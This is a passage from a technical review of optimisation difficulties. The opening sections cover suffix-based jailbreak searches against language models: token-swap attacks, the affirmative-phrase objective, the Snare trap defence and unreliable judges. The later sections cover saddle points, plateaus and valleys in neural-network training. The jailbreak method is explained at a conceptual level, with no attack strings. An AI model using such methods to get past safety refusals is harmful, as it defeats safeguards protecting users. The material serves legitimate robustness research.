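The gradient favours both swaps, but making either one alone raises the objective from 1 to 2, and only making both lowers it. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at "New York", which is a local minimum under single swaps because replacing any one token fails to lower the objective.

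This trap exists only because the input is discrete. If u and v could vary continuously, gradient descent would raise them together and succeed just past the halfway point.

The attacker could also try changing two tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a text of ten tokens, there are about a million single swaps to check, but 450 billion pairs of swaps.

Cardoso and colleagues ran a harmless search for texts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They describe the problem as highly prone to local minima. The starting text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and parallel runs often ended with very different losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite on images, where 100,000 restarts ended at nearly the same loss. However, each text run took only about 80 seconds, so some may have ended while still improving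 rather than stuck in a local minimum.

Their own method starts from several independent searches and keeps the candidates from each in a separate group, so that variations on one text don't crowd out the rest. It consistently beat three earlier methods.

### Testing a search on problems with a known answer

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often text searches miss a solution that exists. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a continuation with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether two leading attacks of the time could find any text of the same length with the same effect. One succeeded in 11.1% of cases and the other in 3.1%. Letting the attacks change ten times as many tokens raised their success rates to only 30.6% and 9.5%.

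The same team also tried to make Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid offensive language, produce particular offensive words. The better text attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. PGD on the pixels of an image, with the same kind of objective, succeeded every time against a model built on Vicuna that accepts images as well as text.

This suggests that the text attacks failed mainly because their search was poor, but it doesn't prove it, because an image can give the model embeddings that don't match any text. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that equally effective texts exist.

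*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes discrete search against language models as extremely inefficient and close to random. It adds that the best attacks often come from human experts, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people. The algorithms in *Claudini* improved automated search in 2026, so the 2025 description may now be too pessimistic.

### Objectives that stand in for success

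An image classifier is wrong exactly when its margin is negative. There is no such formula for whether a language model has given a harmful answer, so an attack usually maximises the probability of an opening phrase that suggests the model will comply. If the phrase consists of tokens t₁ to t_n, the attack minimises

−[ log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_n) ]

where each probability depends on the input and the earlier tokens of the phrase.

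A low objective value doesn't guarantee success. If the phrase has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the objective is only about 0.53, and the model will open with the phrase 59% of the time. But it may then change course. In a few cases, Carlini and colleagues saw a model produce the offensive word and immediately say that it was joking or that the language was inappropriate.

A high objective value also doesn't show that the model is safe. If the chosen phrase has a probability of one in 100,000, the objective is about 11.5, but the model might still give the harmful answer with a different opening. Carlini makes this point in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* and calls the opening phrase a hack that sometimes works.

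*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that optimisation mostly made models refuse less often and had little effect on how harmful their answers were when they didn't refuse. A text search can therefore fail by getting stuck at a high value of the objective, or by reaching a low value that doesn't produce the intended answer.

### Snare: training a model to trap the search

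In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to cause both kinds of failure. Their defence targets attacks that add a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keep changing the suffix until the model complies. The defender picks 100 rare trap suffixes, then fine-tunes the model with four loss terms that affect the attacker's search and a fifth that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

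Two of the terms create the traps by changing how the attacker's objective ranks nearby suffixes. A trap suffix looks better than its neighbours but still leads to a harmless answer. For example, suppose the model complies only when the objective is below 0.5. If a trap suffix has a value of 2.0 and each single swap raises it to at least 2.4, the search stops there and fails.

The other two terms draw the attacker in and end the search early. One works on the gradient's estimates. If g(v) is the estimated effect of swapping in token v, with lower values more attractive to the attacker, the term is

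max(0, g(trap token) − lowest g of any other token + 0.19)

It reaches zero only when the trap token looks best by a margin of at least 0.19. The last term trains the model to respond to a trap suffix with a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. An attacker who counts any non-refusal as a success then stops too soon. For one attack of this kind, all apparent successes were false on two of the three models tested, and 96% were false on the third.

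Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models with 100 harmful requests each. The average success rate fell from 53% to 1%, but they counted an attack as successful only if the prompt contained no trap suffix that would identify it. The models still gave a harmful answer in 124 of the 1,500 attempts, so the share of attempts that produced one fell from 53% to about 8%. Of those 124 attempts, 109 were traceable, but tracing helps only if somebody checks prompts for the traps and acts on what they find.

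Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, but only with one attack method on one model. In the first test, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps and avoided them, but failed on all 25 requests. In the second, the attacker knew all the traps and ran the attack for up to 4,000 steps, again without success. The same method had succeeded on 28% of requests against the undefended model, so these failures are some evidence that the defence works. But two of the other methods had succeeded on 89% and 94%, and Du and colleagues report no tests of those methods adapted to the defence.

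It's also unclear whether the traps caused the failures. When Du and colleagues removed both terms that create traps, the attack still failed on all 25 requests, compared with a 16% success rate with no defence. Removing any other single term or pair of terms also made no difference. Du and colleagues attribute the failures to a rugged surface with deceptive local minima. But in the longer test, the average objective kept falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000, so the search hadn't settled in a minimum.

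The training and test requests came from the same set of 100, so the model may simply have learned to handle those requests safely.

Suffixes that worked on the undefended models all failed on the defended versions, which supports the defence. A similar test had exposed hidden errors in Zou and colleagues' reinforcement-trained image classifier. Such a test may be less informative for text, because a suffix tuned to one set of weights might stop working after any further training.

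### Whether anyone can evaluate a defence for text

The results for Snare also depend on a language-model judge, which scored how fully each answer complied with the harmful request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that, under attack conditions, they did no better than chance on average. An evaluation may therefore combine a poor search, an objective that is only a proxy for success, and an unreliable judge, any of which could make a weak defence look strong.

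Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers should study these problems separately. Some tests could use goals that a simple program can check, such as whether an answer contains a banned word. Others could score a search by how far it lowers a fixed objective, without using a judge. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input, so that researchers know a solution exists.

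The hidden-input test would be the text equivalent of planted errors in image classifiers, but it could be too hard to be useful. If the model responds only to the exact input, the search has no slope to follow, as with the digital signatures described earlier. A failure would then be little evidence of how the search performs on ordinary models.

Schwinn and colleagues want such tests partly because a useful check on image attacks, removing the limit on changes to the input, doesn't work for text. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, and automated ones still often fail. Outside researchers are also less likely to catch mistakes, because attacking a large model takes so much computation. The paper therefore recommends open models, shared test code and public rankings.

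It also sets out objections to its own proposal. A defence that does well on a simple test may fail against real attackers. For example, some image classifiers withstood small pixel changes but failed when the colours changed. People working on the full problem have also found language model weaknesses that automated attacks missed.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says that text may be easier to defend than images but much harder to evaluate. An image might have a million continuous values, while a text might have a thousand words, each with about 100,000 possibilities. The space of texts is much smaller, but it still contains about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defence for images worked, but didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

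Rando and colleagues discuss another reason text might be easier to defend. A language model could always refuse to give certain information, whereas an image classifier must still answer "cat" when shown a cat. They argue, however, that the same information can take many forms, so it's hard to define what the model must never say or to check that it never says it. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case and warn that weak evaluations make progress hard to track.

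## Local minima and saddle points in training

Mądry and colleagues found that their attacks reached similar losses, and they compared this with the common belief that a network's many local minima in training are about equally good. For decades before this belief became common, many researchers had expected the opposite.

Researchers had reason to fear poor local minima. The training loss is non-convex in the weights, so it can have many separate valleys, and finding the lowest point of such a surface is NP-complete in general. A 1992 proof showed that training even a very simple network is also NP-complete. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, recalls that such results did much to shrink the field, because many researchers switched to models with convex losses, which have no poor local minima. According to Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively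 characterizing neural network optimization problems*, the same fear led others to add preparatory stages, such as training first on unlabelled data.

Practical results changed researchers' minds before theory did. By 2014, they were reaching almost zero training error on complex tasks using only stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

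### Why most critical points are saddles

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. Its type depends on the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. For N weights, the Hessian gives N perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λ. After a short move of vᵢ along each direction,

loss ≈ loss at the critical point + ½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λ_N v_N²)

The point is a local minimum if every curvature is positive and a saddle point if the signs are mixed.

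Suppose that a coin toss decides the sign of each of the N curvatures at a critical point, one for each weight. The point is a minimum if all N are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ. Half of all critical points would be minima with one weight, and about one in a million with 20 weights. With the 50,000 weights of Durgule's clothing classifier, the chance is about one in 10¹⁵⁰⁵¹, so practically every critical point would be a saddle.

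This is the intuition behind *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), but real curvatures are not independent, because they all come from the same matrix, the Hessian. With two weights, the Hessian has a and c on its diagonal and b off it, and both curvatures are positive only if a and c are positive and ac is greater than b². If a, b and c are drawn at random from normal distributions with mean zero, and b has half the variance of the others, the chance that both curvatures are positive is about 15%, compared with 25% for two independent coin tosses.

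The height of the surface matters much more. Dauphin and colleagues drew on results from statistical physics about random surfaces, where all the curvatures shift upward together as the loss falls. Where the loss is high, many curvatures are negative, and near the lowest loss nearly all are positive. If each of 20 curvatures independently had a 99% chance of being positive, all 20 would be positive 82% of the time. Local minima therefore exist on these surfaces, but nearly all have a loss close to the lowest possible.

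Dauphin and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which moves toward saddle points as readily as toward minima. As the theory predicted, critical points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved downward. The curvatures didn't follow the predicted distribution exactly, and many were close to zero, so the loss was nearly flat in many directions around the critical points. The results support the general pattern, but the test covered only small networks and the critical points that the search reached.

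They also trained a network with seven hidden layers by gradient descent until it stopped improving, at a mean squared error of 1.0. They then switched to a method that divides the slope in each direction by the size of the curvature there, ignoring its sign, which gives long steps along gentle slopes. In the saddle example at the start, where plain gradient descent needed 36 steps to succeed, this method would double v at each step and need only ten. On the stalled network it reduced the error to 0.57, which suggests that gradient descent had slowed down near a saddle point rather than settled in a minimum.

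### Linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no ReLUs between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues give a minimal example with two weights, which should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1:

loss = (1 − w₁w₂)²

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, for instance at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). The only other critical point is (0, 0), where the loss is 1. From there, the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so (0, 0) is a saddle point.

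Kawaguchi proved that for deep linear networks of any depth and width under the squared loss, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. The proof assumes that there are no more outputs than inputs and that certain matrices computed from the training data have full rank or distinct eigenvalues, which is usually easy to satisfy. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, so the Hessian can't be used to find a direction that lowers the loss. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the main result to other differentiable convex losses. Without differentiability, poor local minima can appear even in linear networks.

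Kawaguchi also covers ReLU networks, but only by assuming that the input doesn't affect which ReLUs are active. Kawaguchi acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since a ReLU switches on or off according to its input. The linear theorem shows that a non-convex loss can be free of poor minima, but it doesn't establish this for practical networks.

### Very wide networks

Extra neurons can join valleys that were separate. In the two-weight example, any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) has to pass a point where one of the weights is zero and the loss is 1. Now give the network a second pair of weights:

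loss = (1 − w₁w₂ − w₃w₄)²

Training can now get from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) with a loss of zero all the way:

1. Raise w₃ to 1. Nothing changes, because w₄ is still 0.
2. Raise w₄ to 1 while lowering w₁ to 0, so that the second pair takes over.
3. Change w₂ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while w₁ is 0.
4. Lower w₁ to −1 while lowering w₄ to 0, and then return w₃ to 0.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved general results of this kind for fully connected networks with any convex loss. Nguyen defines a bad valley as a region that training can't leave without raising the loss above some level, and in which the loss can't get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. The results depend on N, here the number of training examples, which must all be different. The leaky ReLU in the table shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

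| Function in the network | Width required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | At least N neurons in one hidden layer, with each later layer narrower than the last | No bad valleys |
| Leaky ReLU | At least 2N neurons in the first hidden layer, with the later layers narrowing from there | A single valley |
| ReLU | At least N neurons in every hidden layer | No bad valleys |
| ReLU | At least 2N neurons in every hidden layer | A single valley |

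The proof relies on the fact that a layer with N neurons can give N examples linearly independent features. The layers after it can then produce any outputs for those examples. Training could therefore move the outputs in a straight line toward better ones, and a convex loss never rises above its starting value along such a line. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that one layer of N + 1 neurons is enough to guarantee a single valley, but N neurons may not be enough.

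These widths are far larger than those normally used in practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the result for ReLUs would require 50,000 neurons in every hidden layer, whereas a ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer.

Training could fail even in a network that wide. The theorem guarantees a path along which the loss never rises, but gradient descent may not follow it. Nguyen points out that gradient descent may stall at a saddle point or start at a poor point.

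In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by multiplying signals together along the branches of a tree. They proved that these networks have no bad valleys for any target they can represent. Yet the networks can't learn some of those targets in any practical number of gradient steps. Furman and colleagues think extremely flat saddle points may be the cause. So the absence of bad valleys can't be the whole reason that training works.

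### Minima that do trap training

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found poor local minima in a very simple setting. A network that sums the outputs of n ReLU neurons learns to match a target network that sums k of them. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target's weight vectors are orthogonal. The loss is the exact average over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't explain the poor minima. If n is at least k, a perfect solution exists.

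Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of sizes up to 20. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a poor local minimum.

| Neurons in the target | Same number in the learner | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | None |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% | None |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | None |

With no extra neurons, the share rose from 0.3% for a target of six neurons to 94% for a target of 20. To prove that these were real minima and not slow progress near a saddle, Safran and Shamir used exact computer arithmetic to check that the loss surface curved upward in every direction at each end point and that the loss was higher everywhere on a small sphere around it.

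In one local minimum for six neurons, five of the learner's neurons each closely match one target neuron and also cover part of the sixth. The learner's last neuron points partly away from the target neuron it should match. Any small change makes the fit worse, although a large rearrangement would make it perfect.

These minima are suboptimal, but networks trapped in them still fit the target closely. Their average loss was 0.025 with six neurons and 0.033 with 20. Always predicting the target's average output would give losses of about 1.02 and 3.41, respectively, so the trapped networks account for about 98% and 99% of the variation in the target.

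Extra neurons helped a great deal, but the benefit of adding only one can shrink as the target network grows. With one extra neuron, runs rarely got stuck in poor local minima when the target had 12 neurons, but 49% got stuck when it had 19. Safran and Shamir found no such minima with two or more extra neurons, though they caution that larger networks might still have them.

On a small, deliberately chosen dataset, the loss of even a single neuron can have a great many poor local minima. Safran and Shamir cite examples from 1996 onward, including a proof that when there are many inputs, a random start almost always lands in the basin of a poor minimum.

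### Straight lines between sets of weights

Goodfellow and colleagues looked for obstacles in networks that had trained successfully. They measured the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line from the initial weights θ₀ to the trained weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α from 0 to 1

Goodfellow and colleagues tested seven models, and for most of them the loss decreased smoothly. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had a low barrier near the start, and one generative model had a second minimum with a high loss, but training had not passed close to it. They concluded that training succeeds because these tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

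Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the test on more modern networks. The smooth slope reappeared on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the loss stayed near its initial value for most of the line, and on ImageNet it did not clearly fall until the very end. An optimiser could hardly have followed such a line even if given the direction.

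Frankle also drew lines to the trained weights from later points in training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a barrier appeared when the line began at about step 16 of 62,560. It disappeared for lines that began after step 2,000 in one network and step 8,000 in the other.

Frankle's results undermine the idea that the loss simply decreases along the way to a solution, but they aren't evidence that training gets trapped. Training still reached a low loss, so it must have gone around the barriers.

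### Curves between separate solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line between two solutions from separate training runs and found that it rose in between. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*) and a group led by Felix Draxler found that a curved path could usually avoid this barrier. In several kinds of convolutional network, they joined separate solutions by continuous paths along which the loss stayed about the same.

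Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that many separately trained networks were connected by regions of low loss, not just single paths. These regions were built from triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

Good solutions that look like separate valleys along a straight line may therefore belong to one large connected region. The same is true of the four-weight example, where the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) also crosses a barrier with a loss of 1. Every end point in these experiments came from a successful training run, so the curves are evidence that good minima are connected to each other, but they do not show how many poor minima lie elsewhere.

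### Paths between inputs

Vrabel and colleagues applied the same idea to images, with the weights fixed. In the experiments described at the start, they found low-loss paths between images that a network assigned to the same class. The barrier on the straight line between two images was higher when one was an adversarial example, but part of that increase may come from the difference between the objects pictured, because the adversarial examples were altered pictures of other objects, such as a revolver that the network classified as a golf ball.

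They also found connections in an untrained ResNet-18. Starting from random noise, they made two images that the network confidently assigned to the same class. Two rounds of bending gave a path of four straight segments between the images, along which the loss never exceeded 0.001.

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that such connections are a general effect of high dimensions. They divide the space of inputs into tiny cubes and consider whether neighbouring cubes give similar outputs. In d dimensions, a cube has 2d neighbours that share a face with it. If each neighbour has a 1% chance of a matching output, a cube has an average of 0.04 matching neighbours in two dimensions and about 61 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Dead ends are therefore common in two dimensions and very rare in thousands. The argument isn't a proof, because it treats the cubes as independent, whereas nearby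 inputs tend to have similar outputs. They expect this similarity to make connections more likely.

These findings are less encouraging for an attacker than they may seem, because the paths connect different images and extend well beyond a normal perturbation budget. The paths also stay within one predicted class, while an attack has to leave the correct class.

Traps can exist even if all the errors within the budget are connected. Suppose that an attacker can change two features, moving up to 1.2 from the original input in any direction, and that the margin at a distance r is

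0.2 + r² − r⁴

The errors form an unbroken ring that begins about 1.08 from the original input, so an attacker who has found one error can reach all the others without leaving the ring. But the original input is a local minimum with a margin of 0.2, and descent that starts within about 0.71 of it returns to it.

### Larger models and harder training

Recent measurements suggest that the loss surface can become simpler as a language model trains. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) examined 25 saved versions of BERT, an early language model with about 110 million weights, from five training runs. They varied the weights along the two directions in which the loss curved most and computed the loss on an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, an irregular surface turned into a more unified basin between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of two million. Their measure of the barriers between basins fell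 over this period, even though the total curvature rose.

A grid of 121 points in two directions can easily miss a path to lower loss, or a barrier, in the millions of other directions. BERT is also small by 2026 standards, so the result is only weak evidence about the largest current models.

A network's design also affects its loss surface. Chen and colleagues found that the same measure was about 40 times lower on average for a ResNet-20 with skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, than for one without them. The results without skip connections varied so much from run to run that the exact ratio is unreliable.

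Adversarial training is a harder case, for the reasons given earlier. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained with a large perturbation budget gave the same answer for every input. This doesn't necessarily mean that training got stuck, because they proved that giving the same answer for every input is optimal for linear classifiers once the budget is large enough.

Poor minima exist, and a network with no spare neurons may end in one almost every time. Large networks trained from standard starting points seem to rarely end in one, and the best evidence for this is still that they routinely reach a very low training loss. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only networks that performed well, and that researchers may have found those networks by trying many settings and keeping the ones that were easy to train. The same caveat applies to most of this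 evidence.

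## Plateaus and narrow valleys in training, and how far the comparison with attacks holds

Training can stall even when it isn't stuck in a poor local minimum. The gradient can carry almost no information about the answer, or it can point the right way but allow only tiny steps. Attackers face similar obstacles and have fewer ways to remove them.

### Gradients that barely depend on the answer

Suppose a network receives d random bits and must report whether the number of 1s in some subset is odd or even. The training examples give the right answers but not the subset. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with a hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

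The reason lies in how the target enters the gradient. If p is the network's output and h the right answer (1 or −1), the gradient of the squared loss ½(p − h)² is

average of (p · ∇p) − average of (h · ∇p)

Only the second term contains h. It measures how strongly each component of ∇p correlates with the target. There are 2ᵈ possible parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to its own mean square. If G² is the mean squared length of ∇p, then for a randomly chosen parity, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most

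G² / 2ᵈ

With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, so the informative part is typically no more than 1/32,768 of G. An estimate from a batch of n examples has a random error of about G/√n. The batch would therefore need about a billion examples to make the random error as small as the informative part.

The bound holds for any architecture, however deep or wide the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of information, not to local minima or saddle points.

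The bound doesn't fully prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can work out the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs, even though the average gradient contains almost no information about it. The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis to other families of almost pairwise independent targets.

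Extra knowledge about a task can be used to make training easier. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of the slopes in k small pictures, each containing a line that sloped up or down. Training was much slower with only the final answer than with an added label for each line, and as k grew, training on the final answer alone stopped making any progress. They gave the answer-only method 20,000 steps and the method with added labels only 2,500.

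### Saddles that grow flatter with more inputs

The tree tensor networks described in the previous section can represent every parity, which is why some of their targets are hard to learn. Furman and colleagues showed that these networks have no bad valleys. They also proved that every local minimum is a global one if it is a minimum-norm point, meaning that no weights with a smaller sum of squares give the same function. In the earlier example with the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², the point (1, 1) meets this condition and (2, ½) does not. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitesimally small steps, it stays at such points. The theorem also assumes squared loss and a target that the network can represent exactly.

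Saddle points remain, and some are extremely flat. Furman and colleagues examined a network for the parity of n bits at the point where every weight is ½. They proved that, within a small enough distance r of this point, the loss can fall by no more than

C · r^(n/2 + 1)

where C is a constant for each network. If C were 1, moving a distance of 0.1 could lower the loss by at most 0.001 with four bits and by at most 10⁻¹⁷ with 32 bits. The slope at the start of any path to lower loss therefore becomes practically undetectable.

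This does not prove that such saddles make parity hard to learn. The hardness theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, while their calculation concerns the parity of all of them. Also, a flat saddle slows training only if training passes near it.

### A narrow valley

A surface with a single minimum can be slow to descend if it is much steeper in one direction than in another. Take

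f = ½(100x² + y²)

whose slope is 100x in one direction and y in the other. A gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, the first factor is below −1, so x jumps from side to side in ever larger swings and the search diverges. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 230 steps for a tenfold reduction. The steep direction sets the largest safe step, and progress in the shallow direction is slow because of it.

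Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked how the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, changes as real networks train. On a quadratic surface, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. From then on, the loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

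Training can avoid this regime, but it then needs many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. To stay within the limit throughout, the step size would have to be smaller than 0.0009. A smaller network took 3,700 steps to train with a step size that was always stable, and 1,000 with a larger one.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training does not diverge at the limit of 2/η. Suppose the loss across the valley is ½sx², where the steepness s also depends on the weights. The slope with respect to s is ½x², so wider swings in x make gradient descent reduce s faster. Once s falls below 2/η, the swings shrink again. The simple theory predicts divergence because it assumes a fixed quadratic, in which s cannot change.

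### Rivers and learning rates

The same picture helps explain the warmup-stable-decay schedule, a common way of training language models. After a short warm-up, the schedule keeps the learning rate (the step size) high for most of the run and then cuts it quickly. The loss stays fairly high during the middle phase and drops sharply at the end. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that the loss surface resembles a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Large steps bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high, but they also move quickly along the river. Smaller steps at the end stop the bouncing, and the loss drops to reflect the progress made along the river.

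In a simple example, the loss is 50x² − y, where y is the distance travelled along the river. The slope in x has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. After 40 steps of size 0.01, training has moved 0.4 along the river, but bouncing between the valley walls adds an average of 0.5 to the loss, leaving it at about 0.1. After 40 steps of size 0.001, training has moved only 0.04, but the loss is lower, at about −0.01. If the first run then takes 20 of the smaller steps, its loss falls to about −0.39, compared with about −0.03 for a run that used small steps for all 60.

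Wen and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They measured the loss along a straight line between two saved versions of a model. The loss dipped like the cross-section of a valley when both versions came from the phase with a constant learning rate, and fell steadily when both came from the phase when the rate decayed. They suggest that highly predictable words form the river and uncertain ones form the hillsides, and they showed that a toy language model has this structure.

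*Through the River* (2025) cites further evidence that removing the steep directions from each update doesn't harm progress once training is near the river. *AMUSE* (2026) describes several recent optimisers based on this idea. If this picture is right, a training loss that has stopped falling is weak evidence that the search has stopped moving.

### Plateaus before sudden learning

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, often show a long plateau in loss followed by a sudden drop. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and add each neighbouring pair, keeping the remainder after division by 17. During the plateau, the model got the first output right, which only required copying the first input, and mostly repeated a single token for the remaining outputs.

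The model was still learning during the plateau. A transformer's attention determines how much each position draws on the others, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of it that fell on the right positions. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Multiplying the attention at the right positions by ten from the start of training made the model learn sooner. Starting with the final attention and embedding weights removed the plateau, but starting with the final weights of the later layers didn't.

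Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps in Pythia, a family of small language models. They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. On a test of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, at a training step that varied between runs. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads (separate attention units) into the last version saved before the jump gave it most of the ability.

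Baherwani and colleagues again used parity as one of their artificial tasks. Each output was the parity of three of 16 input bits, and the loss fell in jumps as the model learned one output after another. With 32 input bits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. When they biased the attention toward the relevant bits in the 16-bit task, the model learned almost at once. The difficulty was therefore in finding those bits rather than computing their parity. They caution that their language-model tests covered only elementary abilities and models with fewer than a billion weights.

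Researchers have proposed several explanations for such plateaus. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses staged learning as movement from one saddle point to the next. A simplified model in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) has a flat region that ends in a sharp cliff. Plateaus can also depend on which layers are free to change. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), freezing a network's deep layers partway through training stopped the loss from falling, although the first layer kept improving. Unfreezing the deep layers made the loss fall again.

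### Ways to get training moving

Noise works well for escaping ordinary saddle points. On the function u² − v² + 0.5 from the opening section, plain gradient descent takes 36 steps to get below zero when it starts at v = 0.001, and 112 steps when it starts at v = 10⁻⁹. A random nudge that moves v to 0.01 reduces this to 24 steps.

A random start alone may not be enough for gradient descent to escape saddle points quickly. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent passes a series of saddles, coming closer to each one than to the one before. The total time grows exponentially with the number of saddles. With occasional random nudges, gradient descent spends about the same time at each saddle.

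Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* that gradient descent with such nudges gets past saddle points in a number of steps that grows at most as the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Going from a thousand weights to a million therefore multiplies the bound by at most about 16. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the guarantee to gradients estimated from batches, which require more steps.

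The theorem requires the slope and the curvature to change smoothly, and every saddle to have at least one direction that curves downward. ReLU networks can break the first condition, and the flat parity saddles break the second. If v² in the example becomes v⁴, a search starting from v = 0.01 needs about 12,500 steps instead of 24. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the time spent near even ordinary saddles can dominate training.

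**Momentum** helps in narrow valleys. Suppose that each move is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new gradient step of size 0.01. On the function f, a tenfold reduction then takes about 44 steps instead of 230. Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, proved that momentum of strength β raises the largest usable learning rate by a factor of about

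(1 + β) / (1 − β)

which is 19 for β = 0.9. Their formula counts the combined effect of repeated moves as part of the learning rate. At the same learning rate, momentum barely changes the speed along a flat, gently curving river, so most of the gain comes from being able to take larger steps. Small language models that they trained showed a matching relationship.

**Adaptive steps** give each weight its own step size. Dividing the slope in x by 100 would turn f into a round bowl. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that RMSProp, a widely used method, adjusts its steps to the local curvature and also steers toward flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. Separate step sizes help less if the valley runs diagonally. If f is rotated by 45 degrees, for example, its curvature is 50.5 along both weights, so rescaling them doesn't help.

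**Normalisation** changes the surface itself. The function f arises when a linear model has two unrelated inputs, one typically ten times as large as the other, because the curvature depends on the square of the input. Scaling both inputs to the same size removes the narrow valley. Normalisation layers do something similar for the values inside a network.

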